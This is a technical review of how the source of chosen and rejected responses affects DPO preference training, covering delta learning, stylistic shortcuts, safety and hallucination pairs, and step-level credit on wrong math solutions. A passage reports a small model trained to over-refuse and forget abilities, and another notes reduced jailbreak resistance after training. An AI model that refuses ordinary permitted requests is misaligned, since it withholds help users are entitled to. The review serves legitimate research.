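Their theory describes where DPO would end up if training ran to completion. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

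where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training favours the answers that are most over-represented among the chosen responses compared with the rejected ones. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, then $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two cancel, and

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) = \pi_w(y \mid x)$$

The trained model simply imitates the chosen responses.

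Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.3, its usual failure with probability 0.6 and a rare failure with probability 0.1. The labeller sometimes prefers a wrong answer, so the chosen responses contain these answers in proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table applies the formula at $\beta = 1$ with different rejected responses. Each cell lists the values for the good answer, the usual failure and the rare failure, in that order.

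| Source of the rejected responses | Rejected responses | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Another model | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.36, 0.004 |
| The model's wrong answers, with 5% labelling errors | 0.05, 0.81, 0.14 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| The other model's wrong answers, with 5% labelling errors | 0.05, 0.11, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.21, 0.002 |

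Training with the other model's answers almost eliminates the already rare failure but leaves the usual failure at 0.36. The first two rows use random answers, including good ones. The last two use only answers a labeller marked as wrong, which is closer to what most developers do. Filtering improves both results, but the usual failure is still about six times as likely with the other model's failures as with the model's own.

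An unsuitable source of rejected responses can even make the usual failure more common. Suppose another model gives the good answer half the time and the usual failure only 5 percent of the time. If its unfiltered answers serve as the rejected responses, the usual failure is four times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, and training raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.84.

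If the chosen responses never contain a failure and the rejected ones sometimes do, the formula gives that failure zero probability however often each source produces it, so the choice of source does no harm. If a failure appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected responses, the ratio is undefined and the loss doesn't determine the failure's probability. Two sources also lead to the same policy if the answers found among the chosen responses have the same relative proportions in both sources. Pan and colleagues use a similar case, in which two sources differ only on answers that are rare among the chosen responses, to explain why the quality of rejected responses often matters little.

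The formula gives the chosen side no special weight, since $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ enter it symmetrically. It also rests on strong assumptions. Chosen and rejected responses must be independent draws, whereas a labeller usually compares two answers and the choice depends on both. The policy must be able to represent any distribution, and training must reach the minimum. At the more typical $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the probability of the usual failure would end below one in 100,000 with either of the first two sources in the table. Real training stops long before that, so the example is a better guide to the direction of each source's effect than to its size.

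Pan and colleagues also analysed training in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy keeps supplying new rejected ones. If the margin stays small, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to one half for every pair, and the downward pushes cancel on average:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

This leaves approximately supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. The experimental results fit this fairly well. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses reached a win rate of 37.6, against 35.8 for supervised training on the chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The pushes cancel only when rejected responses are sampled without regard to quality. They no longer cancel if a developer rejects only wrong answers,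 so the result doesn't show that on-policy failures are useless.

### Improving a model with two weaker ones

Under the formula, external rejected responses sometimes give a better result. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time. The chosen responses come from a weaker model that is right 50 percent of the time, and the rejected ones from an even weaker model that is right 30 percent of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model would be right 84 percent of the time. If the rejected responses were instead the model's own unfiltered answers, it would learn to imitate the chosen responses and drop to 50 percent.

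*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some preference pairs can improve a language model even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes. Supervised training on such responses would not help, but the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, the delta, gives the model a direction in which to improve.

The first test of this used a simple feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs where both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged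 at 6.1. The experiment clearly supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a delta sets the direction of the change without stopping the model at the preferred answer's number of headings.

A more realistic test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised training on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 8B model had written the chosen responses itself, so the small gain must come from the contrast with another model's answers. No run used the 8B model's own worse answers as the rejected responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have improved it more than the 3B model's answers did.

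Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model in Pan and colleagues' experiments, on about 265,000 pairs written entirely by smaller models. In each pair, they labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. They compared this with training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which contains answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

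| Chosen over rejected | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs therefore worked as well as training on data that cost far more to produce. When GPT-4o relabelled those pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5 percent of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, similar to the score from the size rule's labels.

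These results seem to conflict with the claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. With answers from the 3B Qwen model as the chosen responses, Tülu scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got with their best answers, although the two teams used different prompts and settings. A further experiment by Geng and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also brought little further benefit once the model that wrote them was as good as Tülu. Pan and colleagues may have varied the rejected responses mostly where the gap was already wide enough for performance to level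 off.

Two of the 21 pairings made Tülu worse. Both used the 72B model for the chosen responses, with the rejected ones coming from the 32B model in one pairing and the 14B in the other. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own, so making them less likely removed good behaviour. So a rejected response can be a failure compared with the chosen one and still be better than anything the trained model would write.

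### Why a difference between weak models can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a weight vector $\theta$. A perfect classifier has weights $\theta^*$, and the accuracy of any other depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training makes the stronger teacher's labels more likely and the weaker teacher's less likely. On average, the student's weights move along

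$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of this vector that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are worse than the student. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

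where $u_0$ and $u_\Delta$ are the parts of the student's normalised weights and of the difference vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. Their inner product measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this term is usually small. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs meet the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions. Training still has to stop in time, before the teachers' errors build up.

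Applying this to language models requires assuming that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. A mistake that both teachers make equally often cancels out, but one that the stronger teacher makes more often can spread to the student. This may have happened in safety tests. Qwen's 3B model resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, less often than the 1.5B model did. After training on their pairs, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 percent. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1 percent, so the shared prompts probably explain much of the drop.

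### Olmo 3 and its small rejected model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes using delta learning to train the released reasoning model Olmo 3 Think. For 200,000 prompts, the developers used answers from Qwen3 32B as the chosen responses and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. They filtered only the chosen responses, reasoning that a faulty rejected answer might provide a useful contrast. They had previously used a pool of models with a judge, but few models had openly available reasoning and could be included in such a pool.

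On reasoning, knowledge and coding benchmarks, a development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, although the score for following instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. In a separate comparison, the model scored 71.9 after reinforcement learning without the DPO stage and 74.1 with it, though each score came from a single run.

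The chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so they were not weak in the sense of the original hypothesis. The developers suspect that supervised training failed because the model had already learned from better data. Their results show that answers no longer worth imitating can still be useful for training when they are paired with another model's failures. They didn't compare the small model's failures with Olmo's own.

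The developers made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by extending the original reinforcement-learning run from 750 to 2,300 steps, so the model kept this preference stage. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, they combined delta pairs with pairs labelled by a judge and found that the two complemented each other.

### When the writing gives away the label

Later tests of delta learning had mixed results. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that the hypothesis also holds for reasoning when a 7B model's solutions are preferred to a 3B model's, even though supervised training on the 7B solutions made the student worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7B search model's responses to a 3B search model's lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. It also found that, in reasoning pairs with exactly one correct answer,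 the size rule of preferring the larger model's answer picked the correct one only about two thirds of the time.

The most serious challenge is the risk that the trained model learns style instead of quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how large this risk is when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the first writer uses some feature, such as bold text, with probability $p_c$ and the second with probability $p_r$. Someone who saw only that feature could identify the chosen response with accuracy

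$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If one writer uses bold text in 90 percent of answers and the other in 30 percent, bold text alone can identify the writer with 80 percent accuracy, and collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't reduce that. In real data, Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs. For one pair of models, a classifier that saw only the formatting of mathematics answers told the two models' answers apart perfectly.

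Curci and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared three ways of producing the responses. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Many models with a judge | One pair of models, average of five pairs | Nine models without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
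| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more writers helped three of the four models, which fits the explanation that style caused the poor results, but the judged data still gave much better results. The researchers didn't remove the stylistic differences and train again, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

The results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose weak pairs matched judged data on both Tülu and a 7B Olmo 2 model. Length may be part of the reason. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the rejected responses were slightly longer on average, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached the limit, and in their Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen response was usually longer. But length can't explain the whole conflict, because Curci and colleagues' Olmo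 2 pairs differed little in length and still did worse than the judged data.

Developers can avoid this problem by sampling both responses from the model being trained, because the same writing habits then appear in both unless the labeller favours some of them. The problem remains if they sample only the rejected response from that model, as they sometimes do in safety training.

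## Safety and hallucination training with pairs from mixed sources

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of building preference pairs for safety training. One common method uses a better model's response as the preferred one and the trained model's own response as the rejected one. Although the rejected responses are on-policy, this method produced some of the least safe models in the experiment.

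### Seven kinds of pairs for the same prompts

The researchers used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on pairs of responses to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only where the responses came from. Each trained model then answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers with the worst grade. The smaller pool contained the six models, and the larger one added GPT-4o and four bigger open models.

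| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who decided which was better | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 14 | 1–29 |
| Pool of 11 models | Pool of 11 models | Reward model | 22 | 4–39 |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26 | 4–41 |
| Pool of 6 models | Pool of 6 models | Reward model | 28 | 3–45 |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Nobody | 54 | 30–66 |
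| Larger open model | Model's own | Nobody | 55 | 33–69 |
| Original dataset | Model's own | Nobody | 57 | 31–69 |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the last three rows had the three highest rates. A second set of 10,000 prompts produced a similar pattern. The results don't include the models before DPO, so the worst pairs may have made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

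Wang and colleagues also trained copies of the models on general prompts. Each model's average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks varied by at most two points between kinds of pairs, but scores on some individual benchmarks varied more. After training on the original dataset, one Mistral model scored 47 on a knowledge test and 39 on truthfulness. After training on its own responses paired with GPT-4o's, it scored 37 on knowledge and 50 on truthfulness.

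The researchers conclude that the problem is specific to safety. This seems to conflict with the poor general results that Curci and colleagues got from fixed pairs of models. But the benchmarks Curci's group used included writing code and following detailed instructions, so multiple-choice tests may have missed some of the damage.

### Were the rejected responses really failures?

Two of the runs use the same chosen responses, which people preferred in the original dataset, and differ only in the rejected ones. The average rate of harmful answers was 26 percent with the dataset's rejected responses and 57 percent with the model's own, and the gap was at least 27 points for every model. Taken at face value, these results show that external failures are much better for safety training than on-policy ones.

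But many of the model's own responses may not have been failures. People had compared the dataset's two responses, but nobody checked whether the model's response was worse than the chosen one. The models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their responses were probably sound refusals, which DPO then made less likely. The rejected response was more likely to be bad when a reward model had picked it as the worst of several samples. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model also labels the mixed pairs, but these are missing from their full table of safety results.

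Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured this problem in a different task, teaching a model new facts. They used reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own samples as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, and standard DPO did not improve accuracy.

Their remedy reverses the preference in pairs where the rejected answer is correct. If a share $p$ of the rejected answers is wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight

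$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 1/3$, the weight is one half. In 300 pairs, 100 push the model towards the style of the reference answers at full weight, and 200 push it away at half weight, so the two pushes cancel. They cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. Accuracy then improved with the same reference answers. The experiment is good evidence that the labelling was at fault, but it can't show how much style mattered, because reversing the pairs also stopped DPO from penalising correct answers.

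### How style could crowd out safety

Wang and colleagues blame the difference in style between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own. When they paired the two, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model had written both responses in each pair. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost perfectly. They conclude that the model learned to recognise who wrote a response rather than what makes it safe.

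The DPO gradient shows how this could happen. Suppose the margin is roughly the sum of a part due to style and a part due to safety:

$$m \approx m_{\text{style}} + m_{\text{safety}}$$

Once style alone has raised the margin $m$ to 4, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so the model learns almost nothing more from the pair about safety or anything else.

Curci and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 percent more accurately when the data came from one fixed pair of writers than when it came from many models and a judge, but they did worse on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues also proved that a stylistic clue can be useless across a dataset and still reveal the label within each subject. For example, one writer might use more bold text in mathematics and less in conversation. A pool of writers weakens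 such clues because the same writer can produce either the chosen or the rejected response, which may be why the pools did better than the mixed pairs in the safety experiment.

The classifier result is weaker evidence for this account than it seems, because a classifier that reads whole responses can use their content as well as their style. If GPT-4o refuses a harmful request and the trained model complies, the classifier can tell the two responses apart by whether they refuse, which is the difference training is supposed to teach.

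The researchers also compared separability with safety across 42 trained models. The safest models had trained on pairs that were moderately hard to separate. The researchers suggest that models learn style from very easy pairs, while very hard pairs provide a weak or inconsistent safety signal. But separability changed along with the source of the responses and the way they were labelled, so any of the three could explain the pattern.

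A stronger test is to remove the stylistic differences and train again. Wang and colleagues tried this in three ways on pairs that combined a human-chosen response with a model's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51 percent with the original pairs, 49 percent after they matched average lengths, 60 percent after they removed formatting marks, and 53 percent when they kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these features explains much of the problem on its own. Either a subtler feature of style or the labels could still be responsible.

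### The limits of 100 requests

A rate of 25 percent measured on 100 requests has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. For four of the six models, chance could therefore explain the difference between training on the model's own pairs and training on the pool of 11. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference with mixed pairs, where the rate was at least 29 points higher than with the model's own pairs for every model.

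The ranking also depends on how one counts refusals. An older measure, based on standard refusal phrases, gives average rates of 36 percent for the pool of 11 and 54 percent for the model's own pairs, reversing their order. In one example, the model trained on the pool replied "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", while the one trained on its own pairs called the request "not appropriate for this platform". Both refused, but a phrase list might miss the second refusal. GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable here because they are based on the whole answer.

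A test that contains only harmful requests can't detect a model that refuses too much. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered such over-refusal with a small Chinese and English model, described in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They used the model's own responses to unsafe requests as the rejected responses and tried two sources for the chosen refusals. Refusals written by people had very low probability under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. These side effects did not occur when the developers instructed the model to refuse and used what it wrote. The report gives no figures, but only the chosen responses differed, so the comparison supports the idea that training on chosen responses the model is unlikely to produce can do harm.

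Developers now also screen for simple clues such as length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling both answers in each pair from the fine-tuned model and dropping pairs in which one is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Delta learning showed that mixed sources can still work outside safety, but length needs attention there too. *Olmo 3* describes limiting the difference to 100 tokens in its conversational data.

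### External failures that a program had checked

Poor labels can't explain every result in which training on external failures works better. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the rejected responses and used a program to check that every one was wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by supervised training on GPT-4o's solutions and then by DPO. GPT-4o also wrote the chosen responses for DPO. The rejected responses came from the model being trained, before or after its supervised stage, or from a smaller model.

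In all 18 combinations of a trained model and a smaller one, training on the smaller model's failures worked better than training on either kind of the model's own failures. For the 14B model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1B Llama model raised the share of correct solutions from 59.7 to 63.3 percent, and mixtures of the two gave results in between. The test had 5,000 problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Failures from smaller models also worked better in mathematics.

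Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures are often too close to correct solutions. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. After learning from GPT-4o, the model might write one that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater. This is wrong only when every number is negative, so penalising it also penalises mostly correct code. A smaller model might write a function that returns the smallest number, which has less in common with a correct solution.

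To test this, they took eight failures per problem from the same source and chose one that was either less or more likely under the trained model. The two groups of chosen failures passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. The less likely failures worked better for every source, by up to 1.3 points. The squeezing effect suggests the opposite result, so penalising correct code may do more harm than squeezing in this setting.

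Some of the benefit depended little on the particular mistakes. Using meaningless text as the rejected response gave little gain over further supervised training on the chosen responses alone, except for the 7B model. Real failures paired with unrelated prompts worked better than meaningless text, as did failures with their code tokens shuffled. The model apparently learned something from code-like text in general.

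These results also suggest that easy separability alone doesn't explain the safety failures. A 1B model's code is probably easier to tell from GPT-4o's than code from a model that has just trained on GPT-4o's solutions, but the 1B model's failures were more useful. The supervised stage may have helped by familiarizing the model with the teacher's style before DPO began.

### Three ways to make hallucination pairs

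A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, hallucinates when it describes something the image doesn't show. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference training against hallucination works best when the model is already likely to produce the responses it trains on.

Methods of building preference pairs to reduce hallucination in image descriptions can be divided into three groups. The first inserts false details into a correct description and uses the result as the rejected response, but the model might never make those mistakes itself. In the second, a human or AI expert corrects the model's description, and the model is trained to prefer the correction. The rejected response then contains the model's own mistake, but the chosen response may be one the model is unlikely to produce. The third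 samples both descriptions from the model and has a judge pick the better one. This avoids unfamiliar text, but if both descriptions mistake a vase of flowers for a potted plant, the pair can't teach the model to correct that mistake.

The table shows how many descriptions contained a hallucination, in percent, when Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after training with different methods.

| Pairs | Number of samples | Descriptions with a hallucination |
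|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 |
| Injected errors | 17,000 | 34.3 |
| Expert corrections | 6,000 | 35.6 |
| Self-sampled | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| Expert corrections after fine-tuning on them | 4,800 | 11.6 |

The last row is their own method, OPA-DPO. The comparison is not controlled, because the methods also differ in their images, judges and training settings. Nam and Jeong (2026) tested the same methods in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. Injected errors lowered the rate from 36.8 to 28.7 percent and expert corrections lowered it to 30.9 percent, so both helped, but self-sampled pairs lowered it much further, to 15.8 percent.

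### Making the correction likely first

Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with expert corrections to the KL penalty. If the reference model almost never produces a response, a policy that gives it a noticeable probability has a very large KL divergence from the reference model. They conclude that DPO can never learn such a response. This conclusion is too strong, because a language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a log-probability of −100 under the reference model needs a reward about 10 units above the alternatives for the best policy to produce it often.

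Their other argument, about how DPO reaches that policy, is more convincing. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the corrected response from −100 to −60. The margin is now 4 and learning has nearly stopped, but the chance of sampling the response is still about one in $10^{26}$.

The remedy is to fine-tune the model before DPO. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, corrects the wrong sentences in the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible. The model then trains on these corrections and on reference descriptions, and the result becomes the reference model for DPO. Yang and colleagues also add loss terms that make the model attend to the image and keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

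The next table separates the two stages and gives the percentage of descriptions with a hallucination on the AMBER and Object HalBench benchmarks. Each trained version used 4,800 samples.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
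| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Combining fine-tuning with DPO works best throughout, but these figures only partly support the explanation that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective. If it did, DPO should achieve more after fine-tuning than on its own. For the 13B model on AMBER, DPO removed 4.3 points on its own and 8.6 after fine-tuning. For the 7B model, it removed 12.1 points on its own and 11.6 after fine-tuning, so the two gains roughly added up. Another team's 13B model, trained with DPO on 8,000 expert corrections without this fine-tuning, reached 13.4 percent on AMBER, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8.

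Direct measurements fit the explanation better. Plain DPO barely changed the likelihood of 200 heavily corrected descriptions, while the two-stage method made them clearly more likely. The gain cannot come from fresher failures, because the model wrote the rejected descriptions before fine-tuning, so they were on-policy when plain DPO began but already stale when DPO began in the two-stage method. A run with injected errors after the same fine-tuning would show whether the model's own hallucinations were needed.

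Some of the reduction in hallucinations comes from descriptions that mention fewer objects. The 7B model's descriptions covered 51.6 percent of the objects in AMBER's images before training and 47.9 percent afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models avoid uncertain statements and may leave out details.

### Later hallucination methods

Later methods mostly try to get correct information into responses that the model writes itself. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports that, with 5,200 samples, a model's own verified corrections worked better as chosen responses than corrections from proprietary models. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) argues that rejected responses should also come from the model being trained, because off-policy training leaves its most common hallucination in place. This resembles the result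 from the formula for DPO's optimum, where training on another model's failures left the model's own usual failure too common.

Nam and Jeong train a model on pairs of its own image descriptions, with help from other models. The model describes an image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description. A larger model then lists the objects that the original and the new pictures share. With this list as a hint, the trained model writes new descriptions, and the larger model picks the best and worst as a pair. Nam and Jeong leave out the hint during DPO, so the model has to learn to describe the image equally well without it.

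On AMBER, Nam and Jeong's method lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate to 9.6 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for OPA-DPO in the same tests. For the 13B model, the rates were almost equal, at 9.2 and 9.4 percent. Because the method changes both responses and adds a strong judge, these results are better evidence for training on a model's own text than for training on its own failures.

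## Wrong solutions made to look right

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may consist mostly of correct steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that models learned a great deal from their own wrong solutions when training identified the step that made each one wrong. The gain matched that from about eight times as much correct synthetic data.

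The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on sets of 8,000 to 128,000 problems. The error rate fell slowly with the number of problems $D$, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. At those rates, eight times as much data cuts the error rate by about 27 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH.

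Part of the eightfold gain came from fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions, without any failures. This worked as well as doubling the data, apparently because those solutions were more probable under the base model than GPT-4's solutions, so it had less to memorise. Adding failures accounts for roughly another factor of four.

### Blaming the step that went wrong

To find the harmful step, Setlur and colleagues let the model continue from each point in a wrong solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. If $Q_i$ is the chance of success after step $i$, the credit for that step is

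$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

In one of their examples, four apples and three pears cost 25 dollars, seven apples and six pears cost 49, and the problem is to find the price of an apple. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives the answer, 1 dollar. Adding the two equations is also valid, but it eliminates neither unknown, and from there the model sometimes recovers and sometimes wrongly concludes that a pear costs 5 dollars. The addition therefore gets middling credit, while the wrong price gets low credit because the model rarely recovers from it.

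In most experiments, they sampled eight wrong solutions per problem and defined $Q_i$ as the chance that at least one of five continuations from step $i$ succeeds. If each continuation succeeds 20 percent of the time, $Q_i$ is 67 percent, so only steps that the model can hardly ever recover from score low. They cut each wrong solution off after the first step with the lowest $Q_i$, so that training penalised nothing after that step. DPO then used the truncated solution as the rejected response and a complete correct solution as the chosen one.

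In the theoretical version, both responses share the same opening steps and differ only in the next one, $s$. The log-probability of each response splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{1:i}, s \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_{1:i} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, y_{1:i})$$

Both responses share the same first part, which cancels in the DPO margin, so training acts only on the choice of the next step. Setlur and colleagues prove that, with suitably sampled pairs, this training has the same optimum as reinforcement learning that weights each step by $\exp(A_i/\beta)$. In practice, the chosen solution need not share the opening steps, so DPO can still penalise sound steps that come before the error.

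Standard DPO on whole wrong solutions did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent a decline. Pairing correct solutions with the wrong ones that differed most in wording helped somewhat, but less than cutting solutions at the error. A whole-solution comparison makes every step of the chosen response more likely, including pointless ones, and every step of the rejected response less likely, including correct ones. Consistent with this explanation, per-step DPO raised the average $Q$ at each of the first eight steps, while standard DPO did not improve the early steps that often decide the outcome. Zhu and colleagues showed that whole-solution penalties can work under other conditions, using reinforcement learning on failures alone.

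Per-step credit can also fail because it relies on the model's own continuations to identify bad steps. In a toy path-finding task, it sharply reduced errors when training began from an early checkpoint but did not help an over-trained one. The over-trained model had memorised the training answers through a feature that did not generalise, so its continuations succeeded even after a harmful step, which made that step look valuable.

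All the failures in this work came from the model being trained, so it doesn't test whether the source of a failure matters. It shows that the same failure can help or not, depending on how much of it training penalises. This matters for plausible failures because they may contain many sound steps. Cai and colleagues had the same worry about nearly correct code.

### A model trained to be convincingly wrong

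Di and colleagues took the opposite view and set out to make failures as convincing as possible. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write well-formed solutions with wrong answers, which they call Plausible Negative Samples (PNS). The generator earned the reward

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}}(y) + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{well formed, wrong answer} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{well formed, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{badly formed} \end{cases}$$

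Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained to prefer correct solutions, and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is a language-model judge's score for whether the reasoning is relevant, supports the conclusion, follows instructions and is cleanly written. Both range from 0 to 1, so a well-formed wrong answer gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a right one gets at most 0.5. The format condition stops the generator from getting easy rewards by leaving out the final answer. A second check, also by a judge, fails solutions with no real derivation.

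The reward model can score a plausible failure higher than a correct solution. In one example, the plausible failure scored 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

Di and colleagues then trained three target models, first with GRPO and then with DPO. The chosen responses were the target's own correct solutions, and the generator supplied the rejected ones. The table shows their average scores over five mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks, ARC and GPQA.

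| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then imitation of wrong reasoning | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary sampled failures | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO with failures from a generator trained on a judge's scores | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| RL, then DPO with PNS | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

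PNS did best on all three models and was the only addition that always improved on RL. The reported averages are too low because Di and colleagues divided the sum of seven scores by eight. The correct averages for PNS are 45.6, 37.4 and 28.3, and the ranking doesn't change.

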